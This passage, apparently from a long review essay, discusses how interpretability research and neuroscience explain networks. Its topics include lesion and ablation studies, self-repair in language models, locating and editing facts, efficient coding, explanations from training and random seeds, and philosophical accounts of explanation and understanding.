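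Olah and others make a serious case for studying networks without a theory in advance. They argue that a wrong theory can mislead researchers into finding what they expected, and neuroscientists who favour starting from the neurons have the same worry. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 shows that this approach can work. Vilas and colleagues reply that nobody starts without assumptions, because a researcher has to choose between neurons and directions, decide which behaviours to record, and interpret what she sees. They add that efforts to map whole brains in the hope that function would become apparent have delivered less than their advocates promised. They don't recommend working only from the top down either, since they think neuroscientists have overstated the promise of both approaches.

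### Songbirds with a silenced brain area

An adult male zebra finch sings one stereotyped song. A brain area called HVC generates the song's timing and receives input from another area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected Nif in five birds with a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their normal structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no such effect. By the usual logic, these results show that Nif helps to produce the song.

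The researchers also destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When these birds resumed singing two days later, their songs were much as before. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they can't have relearned the song through practice.

Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day singing was normal again. The likely explanation is that HVC's neurons are adapted to a certain amount of excitation from Nif, fail to fire reliably when it suddenly stops, and then adjust. A simulated chain of neurons that could lower their own firing thresholds broke down and recovered in a similar way.

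An experiment in rats had a matching result. Five rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and temporarily silencing part of their motor cortex severely impaired the skill. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, lists rapid eye movements as another case in which temporary and permanent lesions gave different results.

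Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif's role in singing is permissive. The song requires Nif's activity in the short term but doesn't depend on information from Nif. An area with an instructive role would supply information that the behaviour depends on. Silencing an area can't by itself distinguish the two roles, because it disrupts the behaviour in both cases.

The method of intervention matters too. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers used light to act on the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC. This changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds, but 200-millisecond pulses during singing did not measurably disrupt the song in four birds. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said he wasn't surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations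 had different effects. He said the brain works on several time scales, and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

The finch experiments clearly show that causal relevance isn't the same as a causal role, but they offer less support for the claim that only a computational account can close the gap between the two. Otchy and colleagues closed much of it with more recordings and a model of the circuit, as a mechanist would recommend. However, they still needed the concept of information that a song depends on to state their findings.

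### Networks that repair themselves

A trained language model can't adjust its weights over two days the way a finch's neurons adjust their thresholds, but removing one part can change what later parts do within a single run. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, backup heads took over. They suspected that this was a result of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

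McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. They expected damage to spread, making the total effect at least as large as the direct one, but in most layers it was smaller.

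In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70% of the lost score.

A small piece of algebra from McGrath and colleagues shows why this makes ablation hard to interpret. Suppose an output y depends on a component x, which normally equals the input u, and on a later component f:

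y = x + f(x, u).

Ablating x by setting it to zero can leave y unchanged in two simple ways. If f = −x, the later component always cancels x, so y is zero with or without the ablation. If f is zero while x works normally and equals u otherwise, x produces the whole output until it is ablated, and f produces it afterward. Ablating x can therefore have no effect on y whether x normally contributes nothing to the output or all of it.

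Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

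They also found that perhaps 30% of the repair involved no component taking over anything. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its activations by a number S that reflects their overall size. A useful head tends to agree with the rest of the network, so removing it makes S smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. With S′ for the new divisor, the change in the correct word's score is

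(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Someone who saw only the smaller drop might wrongly conclude that a backup head had compensated. Other repair came from small sets of neurons that differed from one prompt to the next, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single clean explanation.

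Ablation still provides some evidence. The repair is usually partial, as McGrath and colleagues note, so ablating an important component generally has some effect. But a small effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) tested localisation in a more practical way by studying factual recall. They gave GPT models prompts whose completion requires a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to a model's representation of the subject until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal states to their original values one at a time. Restoring the output of the middle feed-forward layers at the last part of the subject's name was especially effective at recovering the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store the fact. When they altered the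 weights of one such layer to insert a new fact, the model gave the new answer.

The successful edits seemed to confirm the location. Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out that, if so, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. They found almost no relation between the tracing results and the success of edits in different layers. Edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little, so tracing was not a useful guide to which layer to edit.

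Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers assigned the feed-forward layers the wrong operation because nobody had first spelled out how the model gets from the question to the answer. In the account they sketch, a fact is a triple (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The computational problem is to complete a triple (S, R, –) from some domain, such as political geography. The reason for solving this problem comes from the setting, since people who use a chatbot expect true answers.

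Their candidate algorithm, based on work by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, has three steps. The model raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then combines these scores, and finally outputs the attribute with the highest total. For example, "France" might raise "Paris", "euro" and "Macron", while "capital" raises "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo", so "Paris" has the highest total. The building block could be a key-value pair, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and another outputs the associated information. Both feed-forward and attention layers can implement such pairs.

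If a model recalls facts in roughly this way, a fact need not have a single location. An edit could then succeed by adding a strong new contribution at any of several points before the final choice, which would fit what Hase and colleagues found. This is still a conjecture. Vilas and colleagues offer the algorithm as an illustration, and say only that a mapped sequence of operations would "perhaps" have led to a better account of the feed-forward layers. But researchers can test the algorithm against cases that a location doesn't distinguish. A model may fail to recall a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt's wording interferes, and a good account of recall should predict a different failure inside the network in each case.

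### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, try to state what researchers must show at each step from an observation to a mechanism. They propose five principles, which researchers can revisit in any order, and a general caution about measurement.

Every result depends partly on the method used to measure it. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use to judge the effect.

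Researchers should treat their choice of part as a hypothesis. A method that examines single neurons will identify single neurons as the relevant parts, whether or not the network organises the task that way. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the wider population carries out the same computation, and those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

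Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. Scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. To test whether a system uses a piece of information, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it, which is much like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test.

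Showing that a component is causally relevant does not establish its causal role. To establish the role, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to name the operation they think the component performs and to derive predictions that a rival account would not share. These should cover where and when an effect will appear, and which later quantities will change or stay the same. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they altered the name and position signals separately. The claim that a head passes on a position implies that altering the position alone will push the answer toward the other name, while the claim that the head matters implies only that the model will do worse.

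Knowing what several parts do does not settle how they work together. Hu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in the frontal cortex on both sides of the brain showed preparatory activity during the delay. The two sides might have worked independently, held duplicate copies, or depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore maintain the preparatory activity, and the intact side could restore it in the other.

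The last principle is to look for what stays constant across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then to reconsider the original choice of parts. In some language models, the algorithm has stayed fairly constant while the components that carry it out changed. When that happens, a description of the algorithm will generalise better than a list of attention heads.

These principles are stricter than much current practice, but a mechanist could accept all of them because they concern parts, operations and organisation. Hu and colleagues don't require anyone to say why the computation suits the system's situation. This leaves open whether Marr's "why" is a useful guide in the search for mechanisms or an explanation in its own right.

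### Explanations that may not be mechanistic

Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, argue that a computational account is an explanation in its own right. They use Marr's example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states. But Marr thought few people would be satisfied unless the explanation also mentioned that the flat drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations. In that case, a fact about the task explains why the neurons behave as they do. Mechanistic explanations of the kind Craver describes always run in the other direction, from the parts to the behaviour of the whole, so Rusanen and Lappi conclude that this one isn't mechanistic.

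The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gave the argument a more exact example in 2014. Many neurons follow an equation called divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the pooled input of its neighbours:

Rᵢ = γ Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ).

Here Dᵢ is the input driving neuron i, the sum runs over a pool of neurons, and γ, σ and n are constants. If γ = 1, σ = 1 and n = 2, two neurons with inputs 3 and 1 have responses of 9/11 and 1/11, or about 0.82 and 0.09. If both inputs become ten times stronger, the responses rise only to about 0.90 and 0.10. The neurons still signal which input is stronger, and by how much, but hardly react to the overall intensity.

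Neuroscientists have found this equation useful for systems including the retina, the visual cortex and the fruit fly's sense of smell, and they call it a canonical neural computation. Cells appear to perform the division by different biophysical mechanisms in different places. Chirimuuta argues that describing any one of those mechanisms therefore can't explain why the same computation is so widespread. She points to efficient coding, the idea that neurons should use their limited range of responses for information that other neurons don't already carry. In natural images, the neighbours of a high-contrast patch usually have high contrast too. Dividing by the pooled activity removes much of this shared variation, so each response carries more information about its own patch. The explanation also supports what-if reasoning, since normalisation would bring less benefit if neighbouring patches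 were unrelated.

This conflicts directly with Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables of an explanatory model correspond to parts of a mechanism. Chirimuuta thinks adding the missing biophysics would answer a different question, so she doesn't regard its absence as a gap in the explanation.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver had defended the opposite view in 2011. They argued that functional analyses, which break a capacity down into simpler capacities without saying what performs them, are mechanism sketches. On their view, saying that a system normalises its inputs means that some part of it pools them and some part divides by the result. The analysis is false if no parts do this, and describing the parts that do completes it. The examples of the songbirds and the edited facts show that evidence about parts can overturn a plausible account of functions. Their argument is strongest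 against the view that psychologists or interpretability researchers can settle what a system computes without looking inside it.

The mechanist position is weaker against efficient coding, which relates a computation to the inputs a system receives. A full account of the cells that normalise a fly's responses to smells would leave out the statistics of odours, and it wouldn't explain why the mammalian visual cortex follows the same equation. Mechanists could answer that the environment and the animal's evolutionary history belong to a larger mechanism, since Craver also recognises explanations by context and by origin. Rusanen and Lappi allow that mechanists might extend their account to cover such cases. But the claim that every explanation is mechanistic becomes less informative as the account is extended.

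An efficient-coding explanation can also be wrong. In language models, the division by S that accounts for some of their self-repair closely resembles divisive normalisation, because it divides each activation by a measure of the size of all of them. But engineers included this step mainly because it makes training faster and more stable. Someone who recognised the equation and inferred that the network had found an efficient code for its inputs would identify the computation correctly but misunderstand why it is there.

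If efficient coding explains normalisation, it should predict how the constants in the equation differ between systems whose inputs have different statistics, even for systems whose mechanisms nobody has yet described. Success would be evidence that the reason for a computation explains something on its own, whereas failure, or success only once researchers knew the cells involved, would favour Piccinini and Craver's view. Networks are convenient for this test because researchers control the inputs, though any result would also bear on how far the learning objective explains what a network does. The more modest claim, that a computational account helps people find the right mechanism, is easier to test, using factual recall. Researchers could write down an algorithm before they start patching, use it to predict which edits will work, and compare its success with that of the tracing results,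 which Hase and colleagues have already shown to be poor guides.

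## The view that training explains more than the trained circuit

Efficient coding explanations are based on a system's inputs and task, which researchers know far better for an artificial network than for an animal. They choose the network's architecture, learning rule, training data and objective, which is the score used to judge its outputs during training. Some neuroscientists and machine learning researchers think these four things explain a network better than a description of the trained circuit does.

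### A short program and a long list of weights

The classic statement of this view is Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They start by noting that a programmer can use less than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. Training then sets millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

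Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by arguing that people have so far needed a compact description to understand anything in a meaningful way. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success, and nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for it. Lillicrap and Kording think good play in Go depends on a very large number of rules, whose importance falls off so slowly that any small set of them leaves out much of what a strong player needs.

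Lillicrap and Kording also appeal to the number of possible games of Go. If a game has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, games, and a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. This part of the argument is weaker, because a game can be played out in any number of ways and still have a short recipe for winning. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and a simple rule about binary numbers gives perfect play however large the heaps are. Better evidence that Go has no such rule is that nobody has found one, though that doesn't prove that none exists.

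For image recognition, they think the description is long because the world is full of facts that can't be worked out from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that recognises many kinds of object has to store many such facts. Researchers have tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. They could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the compressed networks either.

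Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a similar middle level of description would work for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. They say they would change their minds about networks if there were a language in which someone could write a powerful network directly, without training it. The handmade curve circuit of Olah and colleagues meets this standard for one small part of an image classifier.

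Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works. Blake Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, developed this into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They propose describing a brain system by its architecture, objective and learning rules, since these are what an engineer specifies when building an artificial network. Lindsay (2020) explains in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that people who take this view regard the particular computations and representations as emerging from these three.

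### Constraints that make a system intelligible

A list of design choices isn't yet an explanation, because it has to be clear how the finished network depends on them. In a companion paper to their work on mechanisms, *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), Cao and Yamins argue that people find a system intelligible when they can see how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. Sometimes a short formula is enough. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges roughly as a Gabor filter does:

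g(x, y) ∼ exp[−(x² + y²)/2] × exp[2πif(x cos θ + y sin θ)].

Here x and y give the position in the image, f is the frequency of the stripes and θ is their orientation. The first factor makes the pattern fade with distance from the centre, and the second produces the stripes. A reader can tell from the formula that changing θ rotates the stripes, without calculating any responses.

A deep network may have no such formula, but Cao and Yamins think people can also understand a system through the constraints it had to satisfy. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activation low. The network developed filters resembling Gabor filters, although nobody had built them in. The two competing constraints explain why it has these filters, and a researcher can test the explanation by changing the balance between them.

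Such an explanation achieves the most when only one network could meet the same demands, or when all the networks that could are alike, because any network that does the task then had to turn out this way. If many very different networks could meet them, the one that training produced may be a historical accident, and Cao and Yamins acknowledge that there is then no "why" for their approach to find.

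Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins expect harder tasks to have fewer possible solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. By their definition, task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories. The principle is true by definition, as they acknowledge. Whether a particular task is hard enough to force networks into similar solutions is an empirical question. Constraints also explain only the features that the solutions share.

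### Why a behaviour developed and why an answer came out

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish asking why a model did X on input Y from asking why it developed that behaviour. They think interpretability researchers have focused on the first question, although the second matters more for a science of AI. An account of training can apply to every model the procedure produces, whereas a circuit diagram may apply to only one set of weights.

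Class-selective neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one category, so they seemed promising for explaining how the networks work. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that this selectivity could harm a network's performance, and later researchers traced the selectivity to an early stage of training. Someone who mapped only the finished network might discover that these neurons were of little use, but would need the training history to explain why they were there.

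Knowing how a model was trained is less helpful for explaining a single answer. The objective and data explain why language models learn state capitals, because the facts appear often in text and learning them improves next-word prediction. But this explanation applies equally to a model that works out "Austin" by way of Texas and to one that has memorised the whole answer. To find out which a model does, a researcher has to look inside it or devise tests that separate the two.

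Data attribution tries to narrow this gap by finding the training examples most responsible for a particular behaviour. Biderman and colleagues warn that this can mean two things. One method estimates the influence examples would have if someone reshuffled the data and retrained the model, while another measures the influence each example had on this model in its actual training run. The results can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence. Even a correct list of influential examples doesn't explain how the network uses what it learned from them.

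### The dataset is part of the explanation

The 100 lines of code also leave out the training data, which largely determines what a network becomes. The same program could learn to classify birds or kitchen utensils, depending on the photographs it gets. Lindsay therefore asks whether an explanation of vision has to include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording concede that a person who heard the contents and label of every image read out still wouldn't grasp them as a whole. If the training account is better than the list of weights because it is shorter, this is a serious problem, since the photographs take up far more storage than a typical classifier's weights.

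The best reply is that a summary of the data may be enough. Lindsay suggests looking for statistics of natural images that capture what matters for recognising objects. Some evidence from early in training supports this. Maria Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first learn how the averages of the categories differ, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. Similarly, language models' predictions first track how common each word is, then which words follow which, then sequences of three words. A table of word frequencies would explain quite a lot about a language model very early in training, but much less about a fully trained one.

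Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, get further by using controlled tasks. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Earlier researchers had found models using different strategies in different experiments, and Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a model would learn one strategy rather than another. They explain this by treating training as if it followed Bayes' rule. Each candidate strategy has a weight, which starts lower for more complex strategies and rises as the strategy proves better at predicting the data. The model's output is then the weighted average of the strategies' predictions.

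For example, suppose a complex strategy starts at odds of 1 to 16 against a simple one, and each batch of data doubles its odds. After four batches, the two strategies have equal weight. If the complex one gives the next item a probability of 0.9 and the simple one gives it 0.5, the model should give it 0.7. After eight batches, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the complex strategy, and the model's probability rises to about 0.88.

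Wurgaft and colleagues report that their account predicts the outputs of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost perfectly throughout training without access to the weights. It could therefore replace a circuit account for predicting behaviour on these tasks. It doesn't answer the mechanist's question of which components carry out each strategy or combine them. Researchers also have to supply the candidate strategies, which is much easier for a designed task than for ordinary text.

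### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Two runs can have the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data but different seeds. If they end with different mechanisms, nothing they have in common can explain the difference.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines this in Pythia-14M, a very small language model whose developers released versions trained on the same data with nine different seeds. Biderman and colleagues checked each version at 154 points in training for attention heads that help with words that have several meanings. They report that the heads that mattered most were in different layers in different versions. Like Hu and colleagues, they conclude that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs.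 This is a sensible policy for a general theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a particular model.

Other details stay the same when the seed changes. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a little-known preprint on how the order of training examples affects what small networks learn, reports six runs of one ordering method, each with a different seed and a different random selection of 300,000 training pairs. Five of them learned to generalise within 700 passes through the data, while the sixth stalled at 20–25% accuracy on new examples. In all six, the same frequency was strongest in the wave-like patterns the network uses to represent its inputs. The researchers tried two other ordering methods with only one seed, so the comparison between methods is less certain.

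The clearest test comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, using a million examples that fit two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". Only the counting rule accepts ")(", and the researchers kept such strings out of the training data.

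The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which keeps weights small. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 training runs, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of string it was trained on. On the new kind, most networks clearly followed one rule or the other.

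Some training choices had a consistent effect. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, but one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. But networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, and the random seed affected which one they learned. Cao and Yamins would expect this on such an easy task, because the data fit both rules.

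Training history also helped explain a third group of networks. These had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and on the new strings they checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because the check would have accepted half of the invalid ones and given only 75% accuracy. Other one-layer networks trained without weight decay often went through a similar phase before settling on the counting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the behavior is left over from early training, and that the network suppresses it only on the kinds of string it was trained on.

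To predict which rule an individual network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. Some heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, so checking for these heads improved on predictions made from the training settings alone. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The heads were a reliable sign of the rule, but the researchers had not found the circuit that implements it. Their results show that facts about a network's training and its interior can supplement each other, and that a full mechanistic explanation may require more than both.

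### Where to intervene

Someone who knows which data caused a model's bad behavior knows what to try in the next training run, but not what to change in the model people already use. Biderman and colleagues think developers rely too heavily on repairs to finished models. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues would rather developers notice a bias as it forms and rebalance the data.

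This would require a more precise theory than anyone has. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to match official employment figures for the share of women in each profession. Biderman and colleagues point out that matching those shares in the training images doesn't achieve this, and that no known training method does. They hope researchers will learn to predict a model's properties from its training, then to correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably gives the desired result. They add that even this would not amount to understanding, since somebody could fit a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the pattern.

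Studying the finished network doesn't always reveal where to intervene. Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model's ability to repeat a memorised passage depended heavily on its general language abilities, and they couldn't attribute it to specific weights alone. This helps explain why attempts to make a model forget a passage often damage its performance on other tasks.

Researchers can also intervene on training to test a claim about a mechanism. Angelica Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. They varied when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this kind of work developmental interpretability, the study of how mechanisms form during training, and presents it as a complement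 to the analysis of finished models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise expects a theory of learning to explain why models develop the mechanisms that interpretability researchers describe.

Induction heads, which also appear in the GPT-2 small circuit, are the best example of combining the two kinds of work. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training, as in-context learning improves. Later researchers found that a model relies less on induction heads for a task as it memorises the task in its weights. A researcher who ablated the heads only at the end of training could therefore underestimate how much they mattered earlier.

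## The view that understanding requires more than a true explanation

Mechanists, Marr's followers and the people who study training disagree about which facts explain a network's behaviour. Suppose a researcher wrote down all of those facts: the weights, the circuit, the task and the training history. Her account could be true and complete, yet a colleague who read it might still be unable to predict how the network would respond to a slightly different sentence. Some philosophers conclude that understanding a network is different from explaining it, and harder.

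### Explanations as things and as accounts

On the ontic conception, explanations are things in the world. A fallen tree, for example, can explain a power cut before anybody has found the tree. On the epistemic conception, explanations are accounts that people give and follow, such as an engineer's explanation of the power cut to the people who live nearby.

Craver defended the ontic conception in *Explaining the Brain*. On his view, sodium channels explained the nerve impulse before anyone knew sodium existed. Explanations of this kind exist in the world and can't be right or wrong. Scientists write what he calls "explanatory texts" about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" more loosely, for an account that refers to real things in the network.

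Taken strictly, the ontic conception makes every network explainable as soon as it exists, because the running network is itself the explanation of its answers. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the conception for this reason. People who call for explainable AI already have the network and want an account of it. But Erasmus and colleagues agree with Craver that an account can be an explanation without producing understanding. It only has to describe the world accurately, in one of the ways philosophers of science recognise.

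Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein argued that whether something is an explanation depends partly on who is asking and in what context. On such a view, a doctor who receives a printout of a network's weights hasn't received an explanation.

This dispute is partly about a word, since everyone agrees that the doctor has a true account that she can't use. But distinguishing explanation from understanding is useful in practice, because an account that is true but unusable needs to be rewritten, whereas one that is false or incomplete requires more research on the network.

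### Four ways to explain a scan

Erasmus and colleagues test their position on a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained on 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue into four categories, from fatty to dense. Breast density is a risk factor for cancer. When the hospital tried the network in the clinic, its classifications matched the experts' 90% of the time.

They apply four standard accounts of explanation to this network:

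- Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and some facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron and somebody has brought a magnet near. For the network, the premises are its weights and connections, the numbers in the image, and the rule that it outputs the most probable category. The category follows by arithmetic.
- Hempel later allowed explanations that make an event only probable, as when a mutation in the BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer. In the same way, the training procedure and the data explain why the network is usually right.
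- Wesley Salmon held that explanations trace causal processes and the points where they interact. Noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets another that is its mirror image. In the network, signals pass from layer to layer and combine.
- Machamer and colleagues look for entities and activities. Here, these are units and layers that send signals, from the arrival of the image to the output of a category.

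Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. This contradicts the common claim in machine learning that networks become less explainable as they become more complex and more accurate. A mechanism with a billion parts is still a mechanism, and a longer deduction can be just as valid. If a result x follows from a law L and observations E, it still follows when someone replaces L with many smaller laws L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ that together entail L, though the deduction is harder to read.

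The mammogram network uses ResNet-18, which in its standard form performs about 1.8 billion multiplications for each image. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need about 57 years to confirm why the network classified a single scan as dense. She would then have a valid deduction, but probably no better idea of how the network would classify the next scan.

The argument about complexity is sound, but it relies on a broad idea of what counts as an explanation. Hempel's laws were generalisations such as the one about magnets, and it is a stretch to call the weights of a single network a law. Erasmus and colleagues also accept that an explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but still an explanation. The usual example is salt that someone has "hexed" before putting it in water. All hexed salt dissolves, so one can deduce that this salt will dissolve,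 but the hex has nothing to do with it. Many philosophers think such cases show that a valid deduction isn't enough. Craver's norm of including only what is relevant would exclude the hex and most of the 1.8 billion multiplications.

### Intelligibility and what-if questions

According to Erasmus and colleagues, most recent philosophers of understanding agree that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, but that having the explanation isn't enough, because understanding also depends on the person. For example, a student can recite a proof correctly before she understands it.

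According to Henk de Regt, to understand a phenomenon a scientist needs an explanation based on a theory that she finds intelligible and that is consistent and fits the evidence. A theory is intelligible to her if she can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, the theory that a gas consists of flying particles makes it easy to see why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. Heat makes the particles faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

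A very small network can pass de Regt's test too. In the three-unit layer from Bau Lab's page, anyone can see that raising the weight of 1.01 will make the first unit more active. A language model uses the same kind of arithmetic, but nobody can look at one of its billions of weights and say how raising it would change the answer to the Dallas question.

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, explains that de Regt distinguishes three things people call understanding: the feeling of having understood, the ability to use a theory, and the understanding of a phenomenon. Someone can use a theory without understanding the phenomenon, because the theory may be false. For example, Gamow's proposal that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA helix was easy to reason with but wrong. A theory's intelligibility also varies between people and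 over time, as scientists acquire new skills and tools.

James Woodward argues that to explain something is to show what it depends on, and so to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An observer can therefore test someone's understanding by checking her answers, which is more reliable than asking whether she feels she understands. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into numerical measures for very small networks.

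A complete low-level description seems to do extremely well on Woodward's test, because a researcher can change any weight or pixel, run the network and read off the result. But she gets each answer by watching another case, and it may not help her with the next one. People also usually want to know what the model would say if the city were in California, or what the classifier would do if the patient had a scar, rather than what would happen if a weight changed. Simulation can answer these questions one at a time, if someone prepares the right inputs. To answer them without simulation, she needs to know which of the network's internal quantities correspond to states or scars, and the list of weights doesn't label them.

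### Turning one explanation into another

If networks already have explanations that are too hard to follow, those explanations still need to be made easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation, which means turning one explanation into another that somebody understands better. They classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation can be partial or total. A partial interpretation keeps the thing to be explained and changes something else, such as the facts that explain it or the steps connecting the two. For example, the proof that four colours are enough for any map is so long that mathematicians rely on a computer to check it. A proof short enough to read would be a partial interpretation. A total interpretation changes every element. Suppose an account of the mammogram network shows that a variable v affects the category, and a researcher finds that v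 measures how much white tissue is visible. She can replace v with "white tissue" throughout, including in the statement of what she is explaining.

Interpretations can also be global or local. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs, the simpler rule f(x) = x gives the same results, so it is a local interpretation of h(x). LIME's linear models are also local, since each holds only for inputs close to a single example.

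Finally, an interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative one replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close, for example by keeping the total squared difference

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

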